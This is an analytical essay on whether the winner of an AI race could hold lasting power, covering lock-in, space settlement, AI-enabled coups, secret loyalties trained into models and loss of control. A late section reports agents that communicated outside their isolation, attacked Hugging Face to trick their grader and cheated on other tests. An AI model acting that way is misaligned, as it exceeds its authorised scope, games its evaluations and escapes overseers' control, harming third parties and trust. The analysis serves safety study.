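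The objection he takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. AI companies also have strong reasons to help foreigners catch up. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries, so American companies would compete to sell or license it abroad. German manufacturers, for example, would use it to build robots in Germany. Those robots would build more robots there, and the new industry would be spread around the world from the start.

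To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. That would make Americans poorer in order to raise their country's share of world output. Davidson doubts that a democracy would do this to other democracies. He also considers whether a bloc would hesitate to set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. But he thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

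He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. In the version he thinks most likely, the United States and its allies extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also attempt it.

Rivals would have plenty of warning, since economic output is hard to hide and the leader would have to restrict its exports openly. They could respond by sharing or smuggling technology, withholding essential parts or threatening war. Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, but they matter a great deal here. If Fearon is right, a country with 99% of world output still couldn't safely invade one with a secure nuclear arsenal. The richer country could much more easily pay for the defences that Pimpale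 describes, so outgrowing the world could help the leader dominate without being enough by itself.

A single company would find it much harder. Davidson imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and factories. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months, it would have to double what it owned every month. At one doubling a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. It would also need its own government not to interfere. Davidson considered the scenario unlikely but not absurd, and later came to think it would be more plausible if an explosion in software came first.

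### Taking space instead of territory

A country could overtake its rivals without touching anything they own by capturing sunlight that misses the Earth. A millionth of the Sun's output is more than a thousand times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so a country that captured that much could make its rivals' economies insignificant by comparison.

Launch capacity would matter most at the beginning. A country that could put far more equipment into orbit than anyone else could start building factories there, and those factories could then build more from materials already in space. If it also had interceptors in orbit, it might be able to stop rivals' cargo rockets as well as their missiles, and keeping rivals out of space would achieve part of what conquering them would.

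A short lead wouldn't be enough to dominate rivals unless the leader could keep them out. Suppose industry in space doubles every year and a rival starts one year late. The rival would have half as much equipment as the leader and could claim about a third of whatever the two of them take.

Everyone would see the launches, but rivals might not know when to object. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though lawyers disagree about whether they may own what they extract. Nuclear deterrence also works less well in space. A threat to risk nuclear war over an asteroid is as hard to believe as an American threat to risk it over Ukraine. The threat would be more believable if the rival understood that losing space meant permanent inferiority. The rival's best time to act would be early, while the leader still depended on a few launch sites and satellites.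 The leader could try to calm its rivals by promising them a share or promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth.

### Would other countries agree to be governed?

The leader might also become a world government without conquering anyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could become one "organically" if the intelligence explosion is large enough. The project would decide whose instructions its AI followed. If that AI soon became superintelligent, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army or take control of space. Other countries would have power only if the project chose to give it to them. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, and their argument assumes that someone has solved alignment.

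Other countries could still prevent the leader from dominating them. If one government led the project, they could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless they got copies of the AI. This would be harder against a coalition of many governments, which would have more military power, could control the whole chip supply chain, and would have fewer enemies.

MacAskill and Hadshar therefore ask what kind of project would be best if it became a world government by accident. They tentatively favour a coalition of democracies, much like Amodei's entente. Its rules would be temporary, and its members would have to renegotiate them after some years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat once did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, with more for larger countries, so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. However,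 fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

They see less to gain from including every country than from replacing a single ruler with a coalition. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. They also cite a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. These are reasons for the members to prefer a small coalition, but the billions of people outside it might not accept them.

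The note proposes giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition won't violate their sovereignty. Without these, outsiders might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. Such an agreement wouldn't require any project to have a particular lead, because countries could negotiate it before anyone was far ahead, and they would almost certainly see that lead coming. Waiting until one project was dominant would make agreement easier to get but less voluntary.

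The assurances are also hard to make credible. An outsider with a secure nuclear arsenal can enforce the coalition's promise to leave it alone, but then the coalition doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage over it. If the coalition could disarm the outsider, the outsider would have to rely on the coalition's goodwill.

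## Could control last for cosmic stretches of time?

Control won through AI could last for millions of years on Earth, because AI could remove most of the causes that have ended past regimes. But for control to be permanent, the winner would have to want that and build institutions that never drift or fail. To control the reachable universe too, it would have to trust colonies it could never call back.

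### How AI could make rule permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case that control could be permanent in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but their argument doesn't require superintelligence.

A ruler who wants to govern forever must first preserve his aims. Written laws do this badly, because nobody can ask dead lawmakers about cases they didn't foresee. With AGI, the ruler could store a whole mind that understood his aims and run it whenever a hard case arose. Digital copies also need not degrade. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of being wrong at any given point, a computer that goes with the majority of three copies will be wrong there about once in 3,400 times, and with 11 copies about once in two billion. This works only if the errors are independent, so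 the ruler would keep copies in many places so that no local disaster could destroy them all.

The ruler also needs enforcers. Human soldiers and officials die and sometimes change sides, but AI enforcers would do neither if someone could align them. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than alignment in general, since human-level AI would be enough, and a ruler without competitors could use slow and inefficient ways of checking it. An AI's goals might still shift as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could keep resetting its AIs to a tested state and refer hard decisions to fresh copies of the original. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could stop them from considering it, and in an extreme case halt all progress in philosophy.

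Finally, the ruler has to suppress rivals. A dominant institution could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold drop would cut the bill to about 7% of that output. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

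These claims are about what is feasible, not what anyone will choose to do. They also assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or that a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up, and a lead of months doesn't provide either.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They also think that, unless aliens interfere, a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They are more confident that an institution could store its goals and suppress its rivals than that its AIs would stay loyal.

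### From ten years to for ever

A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years, but use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether control lasts depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, and that each stage lasts twice as long as the last. They would need 27 stages to pass a billion years, and would have about a 6% chance of surviving them all. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves with each stage, they have an 81% chance of never losing power.

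MacAskill lists several events in the coming decades whose effects could last as long as civilisation. Besides AGI-enforced institutions and a worldwide concentration of power, they include the settlement of space, the first people who need never die, the design of new beings, and technology that lets people make their own beliefs permanent. A dictator who could design his subjects could make them loyal, so he would not have to watch them. Designing new beings could also keep a free society's moral views from changing, if parents and companies made sure that every new mind held the current views.

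Some of these outcomes don't require a winner. Two countries could build armies of AIs that enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, provided each could inspect the other's AIs. If defence is much easier than attack, a balance of power could also last for good. The possibility of a permanent outcome is therefore a reason to care how the transition to AGI goes, but it doesn't imply that one side will end up ruling everybody.

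### What ended past regimes

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to foreign armies after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues attribute past instability to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. They argue that AI could remove all of these causes.

AI would do most to prevent coups, since a general could not turn an army of loyal machines against the ruler. The effect of ending ageing is less clear. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he didn't age. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first, so not ageing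 would help them little unless AI also protected them from those dangers.

Foreign pressure disappears only if the winner controls the whole world. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. If a rival kept its nuclear weapons and its independence, such pressure could continue as long as the rival survived.

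Nobody has yet run a state with AI enforcers, so the hardest causes to rule out are ones that have never arisen. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They are also unsure whether someone could hack a highly centralised system and disable it everywhere at once. A world of separate states would be harder to disable this way.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called lock-in a weak point of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *weak point in most important century lock in*, he described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but the evidence is still theoretical. MacAskill's broader view that societies start out malleable and later set like cooling glass is also contentious, according to Crooked Timber's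 *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022).

### Would the winner want to rule for ever?

Even if permanent rule is feasible, the winner might not choose it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could not change later. A winner might hold elections, retire, or decide after long reflection that others should have a say.

MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could give up power but doesn't expect it. People who reach such a position are more likely than most to be narcissists or psychopaths, and nobody could make a dictator listen to opposing arguments. A ruler who could live indefinitely would also lose far more by stepping down. Even a more decent ruler might hold on to power for fear of who would come next.

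AI could push hesitant leaders in the same direction. If it made events unfold many times faster, a president might face a century's worth of coups and wars in a single term, and would want much stronger protection just to survive. Leaders could then extend that protection with little effort. Emergency powers have often outlasted the emergency, which makes this route plausible.

The winner could also bind itself to share, using AI enforcers to guarantee elections or give other countries a fixed part of the resources of space. This might make a dominant coalition's promises to outsiders credible, which they otherwise wouldn't be. But the outsiders would have to inspect the AIs and agree to the terms while they still had the power to refuse. Such an arrangement could be as permanent as a dictatorship, and a country that lost the race would lose much less under it.

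### Six hours of sunlight

All these doubts about rule on Earth apply equally to an empire that starts from Earth. The winner would also have to settle the reachable universe to control it, and Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that this would take surprisingly little energy.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and turn the material into mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun, which supply power for more mining. If each cycle takes five years, the machines will have dismantled Mercury after 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four. The collectors then power electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself, and a rocket to slow it down when it arrives. They based the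 30 grams on natural examples such as acorns, and also calculated launch times for a 500-ton machine based on a conservative design from 1980.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket used for braking | Bright galaxies within reach | Time to launch with 30-gram machines | Time to launch with 500-ton machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
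| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These times assume that the launchers get all the collectors' power, and they allow for energy losses and spare probes. Even the slowest launch takes almost no time compared with a journey of billions of years.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

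e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous specks. For the most distant galaxies this comes to about 31, which they rounded up to 40. But because the density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the number to about 700 trillion. Most of the reachable universe could then be out of reach in practice.

### Would the first to arrive keep the galaxies?

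Early settlement could lock in who owns what if settled star systems are easier to defend than to attack, as Forethought suggests. MacAskill adds that auctioning star systems would have a similar effect, since whoever was richest at the time could buy the most.

Defence may be easier than attack partly because an invader has to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that invading ships would have to carry fuel for braking and use still more energy to accelerate that fuel. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that brakes from 80% of light speed weighs about 450,000 times as much as its payload, so an attacker would have to launch about 450 million tonnes to land 1,000 tonnes of weapons. The first settlers also have to brake, but they may need to land only 30 grams to take an empty galaxy.

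An attacker who only wants to destroy things doesn't have to stop at the target. Lasers would arrive without warning, but someone firing from Andromeda would see targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach them. Anything that kept changing course would be safe, but a huge structure that couldn't dodge might not be. The first settlers would therefore hold their territory securely only if they could do without such structures or protect them, and nobody can test that yet.

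Launching first also doesn't guarantee arriving first. A probe travelling to Andromeda at 99% of light speed takes about 2,500 years longer than one travelling at 99.1%, so a rival with the faster probe could launch two thousand years later and still get there first. On this scale, a head start of a few months matters only if the leader uses it to stop everyone else from launching.

The leader would have to stop rivals from launching any probes, since a few would be enough to escape. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group fleeing fast enough could get beyond anyone's reach before its rulers knew where it had gone. A ruler who feared this might fill the universe with "police probes" first, even if he had no other use for the universe. But a rival with its own rockets and nuclear weapons could leave before he was ready.

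Most of the leader's own colonies would be too far away to govern, so the leader would have to make them trustworthy before launch. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued that settlers who spread from star to star would evolve towards expanding as fast as possible, whatever their founders wanted. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that launching directly to each destination leaves little opportunity for such evolution, because two rounds of copying could be enough to reach every colony.

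Some colonies might still abandon their instructions. If each of 4.1 billion had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 4,000 would. This would hardly matter if every galaxy could defend itself, but if attack were easier than defence, a single rebellious colony could threaten the rest. The leader's control therefore depends on strong defences here too.

### Other civilisations

Alien civilisations may already control part of the lightcone that the winner of a race to AGI would hope to claim. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that expanding alien civilisations control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume.

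Hanson and colleagues infer this from how early humans seem to have appeared. If life has to pass through n very unlikely steps to reach our level, its chance of completing them within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after today. They explain our early arrival by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any species like ours has to appear before then. We don't see these civilisations because they expand so fast that they have already taken most of the places from which they would be visible.

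On this model, each civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humans could meet another civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. If ten billion galaxies are reachable, as Forethought estimates, the winner on Earth would get at most 0.3% of the lightcone.

This is a long chain of inference from very little data. By the paper's own account, humans might not look so early if life needed fewer than three such steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a civilisation that set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have reached us from any of 388 million galaxies, so the apparent absence of visitors may suggest that expanding civilisations are rare. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without visibly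 changing the sky, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence that space is unclaimed.

Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely threat to an otherwise permanent order. But aliens matter less than one might expect to the decision whether to race. They would not help people who lived under a dictatorship during the 200 million years before it met them. If aliens leave fewer galaxies for whichever side wins, the loss cancels out of the comparison, as the size of the prize does.

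### How likely is permanence?

None of these authors estimates the permanence probability, q. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, but that figure covers many causes besides one side's victory, so it isn't an estimate of q.

A rough estimate needs two numbers. One is the chance that a permanent institution would work if the winner tried to build it. Finnveden and colleagues' 20% is a reasonable lower limit, and their "more likely than not" suggests a figure over 50%. The figure should be somewhat higher here, because q applies only if AI hasn't taken over. If the winner's AIs turned against it, that would count as AI takeover rather than a temporary victory. The upper limit of 90% is a judgement that leaves some room for failures nobody has thought of.

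The other number is the chance that the winner sets up such an institution and that nobody in charge ever gives it up. This is almost entirely a judgement about how people would behave. A range of 25 to 80% allows for both MacAskill's pessimism about dictators and the possibility that winners share power or change their minds.

Multiplying the low figures gives a q of 0.05, and multiplying the high ones gives about 0.7. Middle values of 60% and 50% give 0.3. These estimates of q are for lasting control of Earth and whatever its rulers can settle. Control of most of the reachable universe is less likely, since it also requires little dust, strong defences and few aliens.

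In the earlier worked example, the rival's permanent rule would destroy nine-tenths of the future's value. If permanence were certain, racing could add about 30 percentage points of takeover risk and still be worthwhile. The limit falls to about 20 points if q, the probability that the rival's rule would be permanent, is 0.7, to about 8 if q is 0.3, and to about 1 if q is 0.05. A party that already suppresses all opposition is more likely to try to rule forever than a coalition whose leaders have to win elections, so someone worried about China could reasonably choose a q in the upper half of the range.

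## Who would hold the power: a country, a company, a few people or the AI itself?

A country could win the race to superintelligence and still not end up in charge. Its AI might escape human control, or a few people might use the AI to take over the country. Even if neither happened, a government that no longer needed its citizens' work might stop being accountable to them. The fifth premise of the winner argument is only that the winner, not the AI, holds the power. An argument that "we" should race also depends on the same "we" holding that power.

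### Would superintelligence grant power or absorb it?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, thinks no human would hold the power. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that AI gives its owner power only as long as it works as a tool. The more autonomous it becomes, the more power it absorbs, so being first to develop superintelligence would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world".

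Aguirre defines control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He expects people to lose any contest for control with a system that is faster and better at strategy than they are. He also expects competition to push developers into skipping precautions and users into handing over decisions. He thinks control would fail even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

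To explain why, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. If she takes a day over a decision, the staff wait 50 days for it. She would lose control even if they were loyal, because they would find ways to get things done without her. Clark (2025), who co-founded Anthropic and so has good reason to want a rebuttal, calls the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435* and says that arguments like Aguirre's are getting harder to rebut.

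In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares a person controlling superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a controller needs as many dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary.

The law is less damaging than it sounds, because people may not need to control everything an AI does. A passenger in a driverless car doesn't control the brakes but still chooses the destination. The newsletter Understanding AI uses Waymo's cars to argue that AI will take over tactical decisions in war while generals continue to choose where to fight and what kinds of target to attack. It adds that people often give better feedback once they see a concrete proposal. A chief executive who sees the plans for a factory, for example, may notice something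 she forgot to ask for.

However, a passenger can see whether the car has arrived, whereas the generals might depend on the AI itself to tell them how its campaign was going. If their opponent let AI choose the targets too, and won battles by reacting faster, the generals would feel pressure to do the same. Aguirre expects such pressure to reduce people to clicking "yes, go ahead". A country with a long lead could resist the pressure for longer, which counts in favour of Aschenbrenner's plan, provided the country used its lead that way.

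Many developers hope that each generation of AI will help them align the next. Aguirre responds with an analogy in which a fern charms a six-year-old into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, who does the same, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Every step may seem to work, but the company will look after the fern only if the people who run it happen to care about ferns. Developers have an important advantage that the analogy leaves out, which is that they can test and retrain each model before they rely on it, while a child can't do this to an older one. Their plan therefore depends on how far anyone can trust the tests.

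Aguirre accepts that developers might in principle achieve control with formally verified systems, whose safety they could prove mathematically, if they worked with extreme care and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. He also grants that AI of roughly human level might be manageable. This concession helps the winner argument, because Finnveden and colleagues think human-level AI enforcers would be enough to make someone's rule permanent. A winner who stopped at that level might stay in control, but would have to keep everyone else from going further.

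If Aguirre is right about superintelligence, a government has little to gain by building it first. He points out that when humanity loses control to AI, the American government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China. The limit of about 30 percentage points in the first row of the earlier table assumed a 10% chance of AI takeover under caution. If that chance is 90%, racing can add at most about 3 points, because humans have only a 10% chance of keeping control.

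### The Hugging Face attack and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unauthorised message board. According to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, OpenAI had accidentally given the agents an impossible task, and 688 of them took part in the attack. Many wrote that the attack was outside the test, but nearly all of them joined it anyway.

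Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to trick the automated system that scored them, and that they attacked Hugging Face as part of their research into how to do it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something.

By Aguirre's definition, OpenAI had only partial control. Its limits on the agents' behaviour failed, but it could still shut them down. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role. Working out what the agents had done was harder. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and concentrated on one week of events. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that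 had taken part in the attack. They were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had studied the evidence closely, but her figure is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure how far along the way to takeover an incident is.

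The attack shows that owning an AI system doesn't guarantee control over it, even when the system is much easier to check than a superintelligence would be. It doesn't show that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The models were operating under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the agents were trying to beat a scoring system rather than gain lasting power. The problem isn't limited to hacking. Newsbeast reports that OpenAI's agents cheated on tests involving a protein database and a spreadsheet, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

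Both sides can cite OpenAI's next models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. People who expect alignment to succeed can fairly say that the tests caught the problem and that OpenAI gave up a launch because of them. But alignment evidently doesn't improve with every new model, and tests can catch misbehaviour only if it happens during testing.

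### A coup that needs only a few people

If developers do solve this problem and make AI that obeys every order, the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize a country.

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to use force, officials have to carry out instructions, and researchers have to develop new weapons. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. Suppose, as an illustration, that a plot needs 50 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 go along is about 8%. If AI does the work of all but three of them, the chance that those three go along is about 86%.

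Aschenbrenner gives this as a reason to fear foreign dictators, but it applies at home too. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. It names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt one.

Besides AI workforces that openly obey the head of an institution, Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties, which plotters could train into a system during development. The system would serve its users normally until the plotters needed it. If it helped design its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought such a system could lose control of its weapons without first noticing anything wrong.

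The plotters would have a further advantage if nobody else had AI as good as theirs. A few senior people in a company or government might be the only ones able to use its best systems for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. The lead that racing is supposed to produce makes this more likely. If a tenfold speed-up turned a company's four-month lead into 40 months' worth of progress, whoever controlled its best model could be that far ahead of the police, the courts and the legislature too. Keeping the model secret from China would make it harder for those institutions to catch up.

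The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. A company would probably struggle to build an army without its government noticing. It would be easier for the company to sell the government AI systems with a hidden loyalty.

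In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse powerful AI to gain power, though he admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one. His reasons are that they run large data centres, know the most about using the models and can influence a great many users. He also lists democratic governments. In 2017, two of OpenAI's founders had already worried that control of the company could make Musk a dictator.

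Anyone who used an AI to seize power would have to rely on it completely, because they would have put it in charge of the weapons and removed the people who might have kept it in check. If it was less loyal than they believed, their coup would have put the AI in power.

A successful coup would technically satisfy the fifth premise, since humans would hold the power. But it would weaken the sixth, that the future is much better if our side wins. People usually defend that premise by comparing a democracy with a dictatorship, and a coup would turn the democracy into a dictatorship.

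The risk of a coup at home can cancel the benefit of racing. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that racing raises our side's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that a dictator on our side would be as bad as the rival, though people disagree about that. If nobody ever seized power at home, racing would cut the chance of dictatorship from 50% to 20%. But if a victory reached cautiously had a 10% chance of ending in a coup, the total chance of dictatorship without racing would be 55%. Racing would then bring no benefit if it raised the chance of a coup after victory to about 44%. Nobody knows how much racing would raise it, but secrecy, haste and a single national project would all make a coup more likely.

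### What would keep the winner democratic?

A winning country might avoid a coup and still become less democratic. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview with Davidson, links the spread of democracy to the Industrial Revolution, when countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. AGI could reverse this. If machines did the work and generated the tax revenue, a government would lose little when its citizens went on strike, and with AI police it could ignore their protests. Voters might still have the legal right to remove their leaders, but someone would have to enforce the result.

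Democracy wouldn't necessarily collapse as soon as people stopped working. Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil. But its democratic institutions were much older than its oil industry, and its government still needed human workers, police and soldiers, whereas a government with AGI might need none of them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best AI with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

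Rules against misuse could restore part of the check that human soldiers provide, because an AI could refuse to fire on protesters or to help cancel an election, as a conscientious officer might. But the rules would not protect against a president or company chief executive who could change them alone. They also require AI that sometimes disobeys its owner, who would then not be fully in control by Aguirre's definition. The safest winner would therefore be one that had deliberately given up some of its power.

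Checking for secret loyalties is harder, because a loyalty might show only in the circumstances it was meant for. Auditors would need to see how a developer had trained the system as well as how it behaved, and they would need the power to decide what to examine. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators did useful work, but auditors looking for a plot could not accept such a limit from a developer whose own people might be involved.

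Using several suppliers would help even if some audits failed. If three systems guarded a government and each had an independent 10% chance of hiding a loyalty to somebody, the chance that all three did would be one in a thousand. The real chance would be higher if one supplier had trained its model on another's outputs, or if the same spy had compromised them all. Several suppliers can protect a government only if it arranges for them to check one another. If each supplier's system controlled a different part of the army without such checks, plotters would have three systems to target instead of one.

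Several of these safeguards conflict with racing. Sharing the best AI with courts, legislators and other companies gives foreign spies more places to steal it from, and a single "Manhattan Project" would leave no independent suppliers to buy from. Governments also can't put off the safeguards until they have won the race, because citizens have the most power to insist on them while the state still depends on their work.

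## How much of the future's value depends on which humans win, and how much on alignment?

If developers can't align superintelligence, it hardly matters which humans win the race. If they can, the value of the future depends mostly on whether one person or many end up with power, and on whether anyone can still correct their mistakes. The winner's nationality matters mainly because it affects those two things.

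The rival-value ratio, r, measures how much depends on which human side wins. It is the value of the future if the rival wins, divided by its value if one's own side wins. Someone whose r is 0.8 would be indifferent between permanent rule by the rival and a gamble with an 80% chance that their own side wins and a 20% chance that the future is worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define amounts of value by the same kind of gamble in *No Easy Eutopia*. The gamble is a useful check on rhetoric, because anyone who says that a rival's victory would destroy everything worthwhile is implying that they would accept almost any risk of extinction to prevent it.

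In his 2021 Cold Takes blog post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky contrasts two ways of thinking about the transition to advanced AI. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people develop AI too hastily and everybody loses. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is which governments, companies and people are in charge when it arrives.

Karnofsky considers misaligned AI the worst outcome. The next worst is a scramble in which countries with very advanced technology try to outgrow or attack one another, which could leave a single person permanently in control of much of the galaxy. He would prefer a negotiated division of space, and his first choice is a long period of reflection before anybody does anything irreversible. This ranking generally puts a permanent human dictatorship above misaligned AI, so it implies that r is usually more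 than zero.

Karnofsky fears that people will overrate competition, because they find beating the bad guys more exciting than avoiding a badly designed AI, and because speeding up one's own side is often lucrative. He also expects them to be too confident about who the good guys are. In a later Cold Takes piece, he adds that the competition frame is easier to understand. These are good reasons to distrust a low estimate of r, but they aren't evidence that r is high. Karnofsky himself gives both frames serious weight.

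How much r matters depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree widely about that. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%.

### Would every careful winner choose the same future?

The most ambitious argument that r is close to 1 comes from Yudkowsky's early plan for a friendly AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an AI designed to help Fred would take his mistake into account. Yudkowsky proposed a superintelligence that would do the same for all of humanity. It would also take into account the kind of people humans wished to be, and act where the resulting wishes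 agreed.

In Yudkowsky's sketch, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a confused wish held by 60%, so the outcome would not be decided by majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he thought the project should fail visibly and safely. He was already revising these rules when he published them.

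To show why people would have no need to fight over this AI, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to solve alignment and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They might ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. The American would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they would have to give him more general advice, such as not to trust his present opinions and to consult the considered wishes of all humanity. They might then realise that they should follow the same advice themselves. If every project reasoned this way, all would build nearly the same AI, and r would be close to 1.

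Yudkowsky had to leave out anyone who simply wanted to own the world, and he admitted he didn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He was more confident about what would happen without alignment. Terrorists might fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and well-meaning academics with tiny smiley faces. He regarded these outcomes as equivalent, and thought the academics were far more likely to produce theirs first.

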